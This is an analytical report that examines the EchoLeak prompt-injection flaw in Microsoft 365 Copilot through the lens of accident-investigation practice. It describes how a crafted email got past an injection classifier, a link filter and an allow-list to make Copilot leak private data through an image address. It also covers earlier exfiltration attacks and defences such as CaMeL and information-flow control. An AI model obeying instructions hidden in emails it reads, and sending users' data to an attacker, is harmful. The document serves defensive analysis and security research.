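| Comair | Left a local notice about the airport out of the crew's flight papers | The airport's recorded broadcast would carry it | Bankruptcy |
| Airport authority | Changed a taxiway with only minimal signs | Meeting the regulator's guidelines was enough for safety | Three successive inspections had found full compliance |

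Taken together, the rows show that each party had some reason to think another was telling the crew. The airport had faxed the notice to Comair, Comair relied on the broadcast to pass such notices on, and the controller had not included all of them in the broadcast. The airport also assumed that confused pilots would complain, but it had not set up a channel for complaints.

The NTSB's own finding was narrower. It gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the available cues and to verify that they were on the right runway. The contributing factors it listed were the crew's off-topic conversation and the failure of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, to require a specific clearance for each runway crossing. So an investigation that doesn't aim to assign blame can still put the crew's error at the centre. CAST avoids this, but it produces a long, unranked list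 of factors, and some of the beliefs in it are hard to verify. Investigators can infer from a cockpit recording that pilots thought they were on runway 22, but Nelson's claim that an airline believed its cost-cutting had no connection with safety is harder to check.

Researchers have also applied CAST to computing. MIT (IC)3's *Cyber Safety* (2015) uses it to analyze a theft of data from the retailer TJX. The researchers said that inquiries into industrial and computer incidents usually stop at a human error, and they added layers for project management, company management and regulators.

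### The form applied to software

The US government tried to give computing its own accident investigators. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and its members, who were senior officials and executives from private companies, first met in February 2022. According to Lawfare's *The First Cyber Safety Review Board Report is Out*, the board was meant to work like the NTSB by reviewing incidents, examining root causes and making recommendations. Two of the board's reviews are close enough to EchoLeak to show how a safety investigation report works for software: *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) and *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

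| | Log4j | Exchange Online |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A flaw in a free component of thousands of programs, and the worldwide response | A theft of email from Microsoft's cloud service, and the security of cloud identity systems generally |
| Evidence | Interviews with, and written answers from, nearly 80 organisations and individuals | Briefings from 20 organisations, including Microsoft, its competitors and victims |
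| Recommendations | 19 | 25 |
| Date | 11 July 2022 | 20 March 2024 |

### Log4j: a flaw that volunteers had no means to catch

Log4j is software that records what a program does. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. One of its features could treat text in a log message as an instruction to fetch code from elsewhere and run it. Attackers can often influence what a program logs, so they could take control of a computer by getting the right text into its log.

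Apache's public notices gave users the facts they needed urgently. The CVE description named the faulty feature and explained in two sentences how an attacker could use it, which was far more informative than Microsoft's single sentence on EchoLeak. NVD scored the flaw at 10.0, the maximum. Apache also released a corrected version, then three more as researchers found related flaws. Users ran their own copies of Log4j, so unlike Copilot's customers, they could install these versions themselves.

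The Cyber Safety Review Board added an account of how the flaw got into the code. In July 2013, someone outside the project team requested the feature and supplied the code, and the team accepted it. Apache's developers told the Board that automated security tests would not have caught the flaw. The Board concluded that a focused review by someone with enough security experience could have caught it, but that the volunteers in 2013 did not have the resources for one. In Reason's terms, this is a latent condition, which a CVE record has no field for.

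The Board also examined how the flaw became public before Apache was ready. Apache develops its code in the open, so the fix was visible online for several days before its official release. On 9 December 2021 a Chinese security company, BoundaryX, posted a partly obscured demonstration of an attack. Its post analysed a trial version containing the fix, and the Board thought it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, had found the flaw by studying that version. BoundaryX did not reply to the Board's questions. The Board put the hypothesis in a footnote and stated that it could not verify it, so readers can judge how far to rely on it.

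Some of the Board's findings concerned the response. Log4j was so often buried inside other products that many organisations could not tell whether they had it, and one US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. As far as the Board could tell, attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, but it found no authoritative source on exploitation, and many organisations did not collect the data. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in systems for a decade or longer.

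The recommendations are weaker than this analysis. Some are concrete, such as those for developers to ship a list of components with their software and for companies to help fund the open-source projects they depend on. But four of the 19 are proposals to "explore", "examine" or "study" something, and many of the 19 are addressed to organisations or developers in general. One of the four is still relevant here. It concerns a voluntary, non-punitive system for reporting software problems, similar to the one NASA runs for aviation.

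### Exchange Online: the key that Microsoft could not trace

The second review, about a year before the EchoLeak advisory, concerned Microsoft. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that investigators link to the Chinese state, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

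They got in with a stolen signing key. When a user logs in, Microsoft's systems issue a token, a digital pass that other services accept because it carries a signature made with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens. Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in 2021. The key should not have worked for organisations' accounts, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens allowed it to.

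Microsoft published several accounts of the event. In July 2023 it disclosed the forged tokens, the consumer key and technical details of the attackers' methods. On 6 September it explained how the key had probably got out. A signing system had crashed in April 2021, leaving a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump, that contained the key. The snapshot had then been moved to a less protected part of Microsoft's network, where Storm-0558 could have reached it through an engineer's account it had taken over. Microsoft had no logs of the theft but called this the most probable mechanism, and wrote that its technical investigation had concluded.

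The explanation was wrong in an important respect, because Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft realised this soon after publication and told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023, but did not correct the post. When the Board asked about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose legally privileged information. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions and eight days before the date on the Board's report. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the problem would misjudge their own risk. The Board found that Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key, even after pursuing 46 hypotheses.

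This is the clearest example of what an investigation can add to a vendor's notice. Outsiders could question Microsoft's post, as some had questioned its earlier ones, but they could not know what was missing from Microsoft's files. The Board found out by asking Microsoft, and it kept asking. Nobody outside the company has been in a position to ask that kind of question about EchoLeak.

The Board also explained why a key from 2016 still worked in 2023. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand, and stopped replacing them in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major outage. It had automated the process for organisations' accounts but not for consumers', and had no alarm to warn staff about ageing keys. Other large cloud providers had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack. Google, for example, recorded many of the tokens it issued so that it could detect tokens it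 had not issued.

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using an alert its staff had built on a detailed log of mailbox access. Microsoft supplied that log only with a more expensive licence, and victims without the licence could not get records of the period when the hackers were active. The Board recommended that cloud providers supply such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months by default. It also heard from people Microsoft had notified, some of whom had taken the warnings for spam. One congressman thought the email about his account looked fraudulent.

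The Board made two further recommendations that bear directly on security advisories: cloud providers should promptly correct significant errors in their public statements, and they should issue CVEs for all vulnerabilities, including those that need no action from customers. Three months later, Microsoft promised to publish such CVEs for critical cloud flaws. The EchoLeak advisory is an example of the kind of notice the Board had asked for.

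### Where the Board departed from aviation practice

The Cyber Safety Review Board's Log4j report has a no-blame statement similar to the one in Annex 13. The report says its findings "are not intended to assign blame or fault", and the board's published principles include a "just culture" and a promise not to focus on finger-pointing. The board's Exchange Online report has no such statement. It found that the intrusion "should never have occurred", that Microsoft had made a "cascade" of avoidable errors, and that the company's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. The board wanted Microsoft's chief executive to hold senior officers accountable for the reforms.

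Safety investigators can name companies, as the NTSB does with airlines and manufacturers, and can find a poor safety culture. No one could usefully describe a failure of Microsoft's signing system without mentioning Microsoft. The Board departs from this practice in its verdict, "should never have occurred", which judges conduct and adds nothing to the explanation. Much of the supporting argument describes what would have happened if Microsoft had replaced its keys, finished the automation or added an alarm. This identifies useful controls, but CAST's teachers associate such reasoning with hindsight bias. The Board reported the outage that led Microsoft to stop replacing keys, but not what the people who made that decision believed about the risk, or who was supposed to resume the replacements. An engineer at another company who faces the same choice would learn most from this missing information.

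There is a case for the Board's bluntness, since Microsoft had left a known error uncorrected for months and a gentler report might have been easier to ignore. After the report was published, Rob Joyce, a Board member from the National Security Agency (NSA), described in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) a significant effort by Microsoft to improve its foundational security. But Microsoft had announced its main programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the report came out, so the programme is poor evidence that the wording worked. The next company the Board questioned would also have read the report, and might have answered less openly as a result.

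Any such reluctance would have been serious because the Board depended on voluntary cooperation, whereas aviation investigators can take custody of wreckage and recorders. In a review of its first proceedings, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) reported that some organisations had refused all or part of what it asked for, and it asked Congress for a limited power of subpoena. It called Log4j an "easy" case because few of those involved were under investigation, and it expected more difficulty with an incident at a single company that had reason to keep quiet. According to the Board, Microsoft cooperated fully with the later review, apart from claiming legal privilege over the blog post.

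The Board was also less independent than Annex 13 would require of an aviation authority. The cybersecurity agency CISA staffed and funded it. For the Exchange Online review, CISA, the FBI and the NSA each briefed the Board on what they knew about the case, and each also had an official on the Board. An air accident authority exists partly so that readers do not have to wonder whether such ties softened a finding, although the ties alone do not show that they did.

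The Log4j report follows the order of an aviation report fairly closely, with factual information, then findings and conclusions, then recommendations. The Exchange Online report has only two main parts, the facts and a combined section of findings and recommendations, so the reasoning from a fact to a finding is sometimes hard to follow. Neither report has an appendix of objections from the organisations under review. If Microsoft still thought its errors were immaterial, readers have only the Board's account of why. The Board was much quicker than most air accident investigators. It finished the Log4j review in about 136 days, and the Exchange Online report came about seven months after the government announced that review.

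## Which design decisions would an investigation examine?

Anyone outside Microsoft writing the technical part of an investigation report on EchoLeak has to work from public material. Some findings are established because Microsoft has confirmed them or outsiders could check them. Others come from only one party, usually Aim, and several important points are unknown.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a method for investigating failures of AI systems that act on a user's behalf, and briefly applies it to EchoLeak. It finds that the software around the model caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. The model may have failed to distinguish the email's instructions from the user's, a problem that clearer marking of outside text would help with. Or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway, in which case training it to refuse would help. To find out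 which happened, investigators would need logs of the email, the intermediate prompts and the answers, any trace of the model's reasoning, and the change history of Microsoft's defences.

None of this is public, but customers may have a little of it. According to Microsoft, Copilot stores prompts and responses in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, which administrators can search. An answer produced by the attack would have included an image address containing the private data. It is unknown whether the stored copy keeps such addresses.

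### Four safeguards and their assumptions

Copilot had at least four features that could have stopped or exposed the attack. Ravia is the only first-hand source on how each failed.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Assumption | Evidence for the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep hidden instructions away from the model | An injection reads differently from ordinary email | Stated by Aim |
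| Link filter | Remove outside addresses from answers | The filter recognises every notation that the page turns into a link or image | Stated by Aim |
| Allow-list | Stop the browser contacting unknown servers | A request to an approved domain ends there | Stated by Aim, with support from a Microsoft employee's comment on Teams |
| Source references | Let the user check where an answer came from | The model names what it used | Stated by Aim |

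The classifier had the hardest task, because work email is full of instructions to its reader, such as requests to send a file or keep something confidential, and Aim's email imitated them. Whether such a sentence is an attack depends on who acts on it, and a classifier can't tell that from the wording. Ravia thinks detecting an email like this is very difficult but not impossible, and says there are too few good examples of real injections for training classifiers. By July 2025 Microsoft had published more than 370,000 prompts from a contest in which over 800 people attacked injection defences. These should help, although they may not resemble an attack on a real company.

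Microsoft's description establishes that Copilot had these classifiers. Nobody has published how they scored Aim's email, how many wordings Aim tried first, or whether the classifiers examined whole emails or the separate sections that retrieval picks out. The last point could matter a good deal because Aim's email repeated the same instructions under a series of unrelated headings. That repetition is unusual in ordinary correspondence and fairly easy to spot in the whole message, but a classifier that examined one section at a time would have missed it.

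The link filter searched the model's answer for outside links to remove, and the chat page turned the answer's notation into links and images. The filter failed because the page supported a less common notation that the filter did not recognize. Willison says Microsoft forgot to cover that format, but someone there may instead have considered it and wrongly believed that the page did not support it. Developers can avoid this kind of mismatch by checking links after the page's software has interpreted the answer, so that the check and the page use the same interpretation.

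Microsoft had dealt with a similar leak before. In its July 2025 post, Microsoft says that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to steal data through images, and that it blocked the technique. It also says that it looks beyond each reported flaw to protect against variants. Aim's notation was such a variant, so an investigator would want to know what Microsoft's search for variants had covered and, because the post gives no dates, whether the search came before Aim's report.

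The copy of the allow-list that Aim published has 29 different entries, 11 of which admit every subdomain of a domain. One of those 11 covers SharePoint, so the list admitted sites that a stranger could open by becoming a Microsoft customer. Aim's SharePoint route used a site belonging to the attacker. A browser receives the list along with the page, so any Copilot user could have checked Aim's copy at the time.

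Accounts differ on what the Teams service did with the request. Willison calls it an open redirect, an address that sends the browser to another address. Ravia says the service fetched the outside address itself, and that the browser would not have followed a redirect. The Microsoft employee's comment also supports a fetch. The difference affects where investigators would look for evidence. If the service redirected the browser, a company's own network logs could show its computers contacting the attacker's server. If the service fetched the address, those logs would show only a connection to Teams, and Microsoft would hold the records of the outside request.

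Source references are a weaker safeguard because they inform the user but do not block anything. The browser would have requested the image as soon as the answer appeared, so a truthful reference to a strange email would have come too late to prevent the leak. It might still have led someone to report the email. The references failed because the model that had read the attacker's text also decided which sources to name. Software outside the model could instead compile the list from a record of what Copilot fetched. The current product seems to do something like this in at least one case. Microsoft explains that a file with a restricted label can appear in an answer's citations even though Copilot has not used its content.

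Aim's attack had to get past the classifier, the filter and the allow-list, so any one of them would have stopped it had it worked. But after one barrier is repaired, an attacker can look for another wording, notation or relay, much as Aim switched from SharePoint to Teams. An investigator would therefore also ask why preventing the leak depended on these barriers at all.

### The decisions behind the safeguards

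Copilot is known to have put outside email and internal files into the same model input. This lets it answer questions that need both, such as whether the offer in a supplier's email fits the department budget in an internal spreadsheet. Outside text is also meant to influence the answer. As Microsoft points out in its July 2025 post, any text is included in a model's input because it might affect the output.

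Aim uses the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where outside text in that shared input makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia sees this as a breach of the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs. An outside email isn't authorized to access internal data, but it can exploit the model's access, much as an ordinary program can misuse a more privileged one.

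Willison does not think this needs a new term, because he sees it as the original problem of prompt injection. Ravia argues that the term has practical value, because distinguishing stack overflows from other buffer overflows (a family of memory errors) helped programmers develop a specific defence.

The term helps an investigator identify the event to look for in the logs, which is the point where outside text led to the use of internal data. It is less useful as an explanation, because "violation" implies a boundary and Copilot does not appear to have had one inside the model's input. Consent is also hard to determine. If a client emails to ask for last quarter's figures and the employee tells Copilot to draft a reply, the model uses internal data because an outsider asked for it, and nothing is wrong. To distinguish this case from EchoLeak, the system would need information about what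 the employee had agreed to, and a question about annual leave provides very little.

Copilot's answers could also load images from addresses that the model had written. EchoLeak needed such an address, which the model composed after reading a stranger's email. Microsoft has not explained why it allowed this. The allow-list includes servers for app icons, LinkedIn media and SharePoint, so the page evidently displayed many kinds of image, but Copilot's own software could have supplied the addresses for many of them. Only Microsoft knows how many features would have stopped working if the page had refused addresses written by the model.

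Microsoft requires a user to start or approve actions that could send content out, such as sending an email. Loading an image in an answer can also send content out, but the user did not have to approve it, presumably because nobody regarded displaying an answer as an action.

The allow-list's trust in whole Microsoft domains has a similar explanation. If a list names every server individually, someone has to update it whenever a product team adds one, and pictures disappear from answers when they forget. The Teams relay also made sense in its own setting. It fetches preview images so that outside websites connect to Microsoft's server instead of the employee's computer, which protects the employee's privacy. The relay became dangerous when Copilot's page trusted it and a model that had read outside text could write the address it would fetch. Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat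 Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that in EchoLeak and a similar leak, every component can appear legitimate in isolation and the violation lies in the combination. Separate reviews of Teams and Copilot could easily have passed both.

Finally, the user could not see which source had influenced the answer. A short answer with a few references is easier to read than a list of everything Copilot fetched. Reddy and Gujral suggest a notice that an answer includes an external source. In an office that receives a lot of outside email, that notice might appear so often that people would stop reading it.

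### Would removing one element have stopped the leak?

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak data. Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick a system with all three into handing over its user's data. Copilot had all three, so completely removing any one would have stopped EchoLeak. In practice, Microsoft or its customers could have removed each only in part.

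The clearest design decision to examine is letting Copilot read untrusted content. If Copilot had ignored outside email, Aim's message would have done no harm. *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026), an article on the administrator site Office 365 IT Pros, describes a rule Microsoft has since built that makes email from outside domains invisible to Copilot, including messages that arrived before the rule took effect. The rule is off by default. Microsoft put it in public preview in July 2026 and plans general release for late January 2027.

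A drawback of the rule is that Copilot's answers also lose information from clients and partners. The article suggests applying it only to likely targets such as executives. The rule identifies outside email by the sender's domain, so a message that a colleague forwards would presumably count as internal. An attacker might also still get text into a shared document.

Private data is harder to remove, because customers pay for Copilot's access to it. Administrators can label files and emails so that Copilot does not use their content. If the most sensitive documents had been labelled, Aim's attack would still have run, but it could have taken less data. The chat history would have remained in the model's input, and Microsoft notes that these controls do not scan files that users upload directly into a prompt.

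Vendors usually block the routes by which data can leave, according to Willison, and this inconveniences users least. If the page had refused to load images from addresses written by the model, Aim's zero-click attack would have failed, but the earlier version would still have worked if a user clicked its link. Blocking both images and links would have stopped the leak, although an injected email could still have made Copilot give a false answer. However, it is hard to find every route. Microsoft's list of known routes includes tools that an assistant can use and covert signals, where an outsider learns one bit of information from whether the assistant used a tool. Researchers have continued to find routes out of Copilot. Okemwa (2026), in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, reported one through a domain on Aim's published list, and Simonovich (2026), in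 *ReLeak*, described three more zero-click chains.

Reddy and Gujral tried a more detailed version of this test, using a table that compares eight defences against six parts of the attack. They expect a strict allow-list to stop the zero-click leak, and expect separating trusted from untrusted text to fail if used alone. The table should be read with caution, because in the text they write that strict separation could have blocked EchoLeak, and that the attack "fails by design" if Copilot does not use email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. They also attribute the table's results to "our tests", although they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments.

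### Microsoft's account of its defences

Microsoft's July 2025 post, published about a month after the advisory, does not mention EchoLeak, but it is the company's fullest explanation of how it approaches such attacks. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances, from deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, and says that reliably detecting every injection is still an open research problem.

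Its probabilistic defences include classifiers and Spotlighting, a technique that marks outside text so the model can recognise it. The software can put random markers around the text, insert a special character between its words, or encode it, and then instruct the model not to obey anything marked this way. Spotlighting is directly relevant to the shared-input decision, but it is unknown whether Copilot applied it to email in January 2025. The deterministic defences include access permissions, blocking known routes for leaking data, and requiring the user's approval for certain actions.

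Microsoft also says that it does not rely on blocking every injection, and designs its systems so that a successful one does no harm. This principle is sound, and it makes the failures of the link filter and the allow-list more serious than the failure of the classifier. Microsoft expected some injections to reach the model, and these two controls were supposed to stop data from leaving when that happened.

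Those two barriers also show that a fixed rule gives a guarantee only for the cases its designers thought of. The link filter may have caught every link in the notations it covered, but it offered no protection against links in the other notation that Aim found. Willison's objection to classifiers is instead that a product that catches 95 per cent of attacks would fail by the standards of web security, where an attacker can keep trying until something works.

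Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, published in June 2026, went further and said that "security can't depend solely on probabilistic mitigations". It proposes labeling all data that an assistant reads. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it. Anything the model produces inherits the strictest combination of its sources' labels, and software outside the model checks the labels before each action.

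EchoLeak makes a good test case. Suppose the private document is open to the employee and the finance team, and the outside email to the employee and its sender. An answer based on both may go only to people who could read both:

Permitted readers = {employee, finance team} ∩ {employee, outsider} = {employee}

The result does not include the attacker, so the software should stop any transfer to the attacker's server, however persuasive the email was. To do this, it has to recognise that loading an image is a transfer. Microsoft suggests treating a link as a public channel unless its host is explicitly on an allow-list. Copilot's 2025 allow-list included the Teams service, so this check could have let EchoLeak's request through. The method therefore still depends on someone having examined what the approved services do.

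The June 2026 post describes prototypes with incomplete coverage for a coding assistant and a developers' toolkit, and does not say that Microsoft 365 Copilot uses the method. For Copilot, Microsoft has continued to add classifiers. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a filter that quarantines suspicious emails before they reach the mailbox, and Microsoft (2026) uses injection classifiers to guard what Copilot remembers between conversations. A mailbox filter can examine a whole email at once, but it still has to recognise instructions that read as if they were meant for a person.

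Microsoft's undated guidance for developers, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, recommends many layers of defence but acknowledges that they add complexity and delay, and that some of them block legitimate work.

### Designs that separate instructions from data

Researchers have tried to build the missing boundary into the system itself. In the best-known design, CaMeL (2025), one model turns the user's request into a small program that lists the steps to take. A second, quarantined model extracts values from the untrusted text, such as a date or a name, and the program stores them in variables. Before each action, policies check where the values came from. An email can therefore supply a wrong date, but it should not be able to add a step to the program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the design as suitable for companies that cannot retrain the underlying model,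 because the controls sit outside it. It also criticises the choice of Python for the programs, because its features make it difficult to prove in advance where data will go.

*Heads of Security* (2026) puts the boundary inside the model instead. Its design assigns all text returned by tools to an untrusted channel, which the model processes differently from the user's request. Someone still has to decide what belongs in that channel. For tests on web pages, the researchers treated fixed buttons as trusted and anything a site's users could write as untrusted. In an office, the same decision would arise for a forwarded email or a document that a client helped write.

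Most measurements of these designs come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an AI assistant ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and chat systems and plants attacks in the data the assistant reads. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested 935 conventional injections against seven defences and an undefended system. No more than 0.7 per cent succeeded against any of them, and the rate for the undefended system was 0.2 per cent, which suggests that newer models have learned to resist familiar attacks.

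The researchers then tried 108 attacks that contained no instructions. The attacker's text imitated the punctuation that separates data fields, so that part of it looked like a trusted field. These attacks succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time. CaMeL without its policies reduced this only to 25.0 per cent, because the quarantined model still extracted wrong values. The policies should have caught more, but the software lost the label marking data as untrusted when the quarantined model extracted a value, which is a programming error rather than a flaw in the idea. Copilot's link filter probably had a programming error as well.

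The low figure for conventional injections does not show that a current model would have ignored Aim's email. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks suited to the defence it faces. It tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model, with an injection filter called PIGuard. The filter stopped every standard attack, but the tailored attacks succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time. Aim likewise wrote its email to get past a particular classifier.

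The PIGuard filter also reduced the share of normal tasks the model completed when no attack was present, from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. Few companies would pay for an office assistant that fails at nearly half its work. *ActGuard* (2026) points out that defences can block legitimate instructions from third parties along with the attacks, a problem that some tests miss. It uses a second benchmark, AgentDyn, which includes such instructions and gives a defence a lower score for blocking them. Ordinary work email contains many instructions of this kind.

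How much freedom users give the assistant also matters. In AutoDojo's banking tasks, 13.9 per cent of attacks on an undefended Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded when the user specified the task fully, and 66.7 per cent succeeded when the user left most of it open. CaMeL works best with fully specified tasks because it plans the steps before reading any untrusted text. A request to "deal with this email" gives it little to plan from.

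The original version of CaMeL might not have stopped EchoLeak, because its policies covered actions and Copilot leaked data through its answer. For its tests, *Agent Data Injection Attacks* had to extend the policies to detect unsafe data in the final answer to the user.

An investigator should also avoid judging Microsoft by designs that did not yet exist. CaMeL became public around April 2025, about three months after Aim reported the flaw, and Microsoft's information-flow tools for developers came a year later. Spotlighting was available from 2024, so an investigator could fairly ask whether Copilot used it on email. Narrow allow-lists, and filters that parse links the same way the page does, required no new research.

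## Which organisational conditions would it examine, and what would it recommend?

The second half of the investigation would examine how Copilot came to be deployed with a broad allow-list and an incomplete link filter, and why the repair took until May. Microsoft holds most of the records needed to answer these questions. The public evidence consists of the finder's account of the repair, a few sentences from Microsoft, and a series of earlier leaks that outside researchers reported and dated.

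### Why the repair took so long

Gruss told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side" to fix a flaw like this. He explained that the vulnerability was very new and that it took time to involve the right Microsoft teams and educate them about it and the possible fixes. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim kept its research private until the fix was complete.

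This account comes from Gruss, whose company found the flaw and had a commercial interest in calling it new. He could tell how long Microsoft took and whether Aim's attack still worked, but he presumably knew about Microsoft's internal teams only what its staff told him. Microsoft has not published its own version, and it did not say in its statement to Fortune how long the work had taken.

It is plausible that Microsoft had difficulty finding the right teams. The attack passed through an injection classifier, Copilot's chat page, the browser's allow-list and a Teams service, and one team is unlikely to have looked after all four. Microsoft reacted faster to another Copilot flaw that seems to have involved fewer parts. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, published by the security training company Pistachio, describes a flaw that left some files out of customers'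 audit logs. Zack Korman, who wrote the article, reported the flaw on 4 July 2025 and saw Copilot's behaviour change within six days, although Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August.

The repair may have been done well even though it took a long time. The problems Microsoft found in May could mean that the April fix was too narrow, or that its engineers were looking for variants of the attack, which the company says it does with every report. Microsoft's case log would help settle this if it records when each team received the report, what the April fix changed and who found the later problems.

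An investigator should also ask what protected customers in the meantime. For example, Microsoft could have taken the Teams service off the allow-list in January, which would have stopped Aim's version of the attack while work continued on the rest, but might have removed images from many customers' answers. It is unknown whether anyone at Microsoft considered such a temporary measure, or whether the company took one.

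### Warnings before 2025

Indirect prompt injection had been public for about two years when Aim reported EchoLeak. Greshake and colleagues described it in a 2023 paper that Microsoft cites in its July 2025 post. The post also mentions an image leak reported by Johann Rehberger, who demonstrated indirect prompt injection in Bing Chat, then Microsoft's consumer chatbot, in 2023. A comment or advertisement on a web page could make the chatbot put private text into an image address. According to *Bing Chat*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, Microsoft's fix apparently included an allow-list that limited images to four Bing servers.

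Rehberger then found the image leak in two more Microsoft products. In the Azure AI Playground, a site for trying out models, Microsoft apparently added a space to the image notation so that the page no longer recognised it, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub disabled images from untrusted domains in its coding assistant, Willison reports in *GitHub Copilot Chat*.

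Other companies had the same problem. Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, lists eleven products from five companies in which he had found it, and elsewhere he credits Microsoft as the first vendor to acknowledge and address it. *Trust No AI* also warns that programs such as Slack and Teams automatically contact the address in a link to build a preview, so an injected instruction can use the preview to send data out. EchoLeak used a Teams preview service differently, as a relay for Copilot's page, but a reviewer who had read the warning would have had reason to examine that service.

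The closest precedent was in Microsoft 365 Copilot itself. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an attack that began with an email or shared document containing the attacker's instructions. When the user asked Copilot about it, Copilot searched for other emails as instructed and wrote their contents into a link in invisible characters. The data left when the user clicked the link. Rehberger's demonstrations extracted sales figures and login codes.

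He first reported only the invisible characters, on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the case the next day as low severity. He replied that the severity would not be low if the technique were part of a longer attack, but received no answer. On 10 February he submitted the whole attack, and Microsoft opened an internal case three days later. In April it asked for time until the end of May, and in mid-May it said it was still working on a comprehensive fix. By 2 July the attack no longer worked.

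| Product | Report | Repair | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | 15 June 2023 | 68 days |
| Azure AI Playground | 24 July 2023 | 13 September 2023 | 51 days |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, whole 2024 attack | 10 February 2024 | By 2 July 2024 | At most 143 days |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | About four months |

The first three rows use Rehberger's dates. His 2024 Copilot case may have taken about as long as EchoLeak, and a later Copilot leak took from October 2025 to March 2026. If novelty slowed Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak in 2025, the similar delays before and after it need another explanation. Three cases are not many, and each may have been difficult in its own way, but they suggest that this kind of repair to Copilot was generally slow.

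News coverage of Copilot's exposure to hostile email continued that summer. In August 2024 Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, presented attacks on Copilot at the DEF CON hacking conference. Willison describes a video in which asking Copilot to summarise an email causes a leak.

### How far did the 2024 repair go?

Rehberger did not know what Microsoft had changed, but he saw that Copilot no longer displayed links. He asked Microsoft to share the details so that others in the industry could learn from them, but got no response.

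What he observed resembles the link filter that Aim had to get past in January 2025. If that filter was the 2024 fix, EchoLeak exploited a gap in the fix for its predecessor. This is a hypothesis, but Microsoft's July 2025 post lends it some support. The company writes that after Rehberger's image report it also blocked other techniques, "such as the generation of certain untrusted links". This wording does not specify which links.

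An investigator would need the specification for the repair and Microsoft's tests of it. These would show whether the engineers meant to block every outside address in an answer or only the kind of link in Rehberger's report, and whether they tested images and less common notations. Rehberger had recommended that Copilot stop interpreting the invisible characters, stop calling tools automatically and, ideally, stop displaying links. The first two changes alone would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Aim's attack used ordinary text and took data already in the model's context. The investigator would therefore also want to know which recommendations Microsoft rejected, and why.

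The investigation would also examine whether the lesson reached other teams. Bing's 2023 allow-list admitted four servers, while Copilot's in 2025 had 29 different entries. An office assistant may well need images from more places, but the difference is large enough to ask whether the people who wrote Copilot's list knew why Bing's was so short.

The investigation would also examine the first report's "low" rating. The rating was defensible because invisible characters do little harm alone, and Microsoft did act once it saw the whole attack. But Microsoft left the outside researcher to show how the pieces fitted together. EchoLeak was also a chain, and some of its steps would probably have looked minor if reported separately. One case does not establish a pattern, so the investigation would sample other closed reports on Copilot to see whether Microsoft often rated such pieces in isolation.

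### Questions for Microsoft

The public record leaves at least five other questions open. Each has an obvious document and an obvious person to ask.

| Subject | Question | Document | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Did anyone foresee an outsider's email and private files meeting in the model's input? | Copilot's threat model and any revisions after February 2024 | The security architect responsible for it |
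| Release | Who accepted the remaining risk, and on what evidence? | The release review and the record of accepted risks | The executive who approved the release |
| Allow-list | Who could add a server, and who checked what it did with outside addresses? | The list's change history, with requesters and approvers | The owners of the chat page and the Teams preview service |
| Classifier | How often did it miss instructions written as if for a person? | Test results for the version in use in January 2025, and its score for Aim's email | The team that set its threshold |
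| Harm | What is the evidence that no customer was affected? | The log searches, their results and how long Microsoft kept each log | The analyst who ran the searches |

The rest of the report would depend on whether Microsoft's staff had foreseen the leak when they modelled threats. If they had, and someone decided to accept the risk, the investigator would examine that decision and the information behind it. If nobody had foreseen it, the fault would lie in how the company looks for threats. Microsoft now advises developers to assess the risk of injection while designing a product. The guidance is undated, so it would be unfair to judge Copilot's original release by it, but an investigator could ask what the equivalent advice was at the time.

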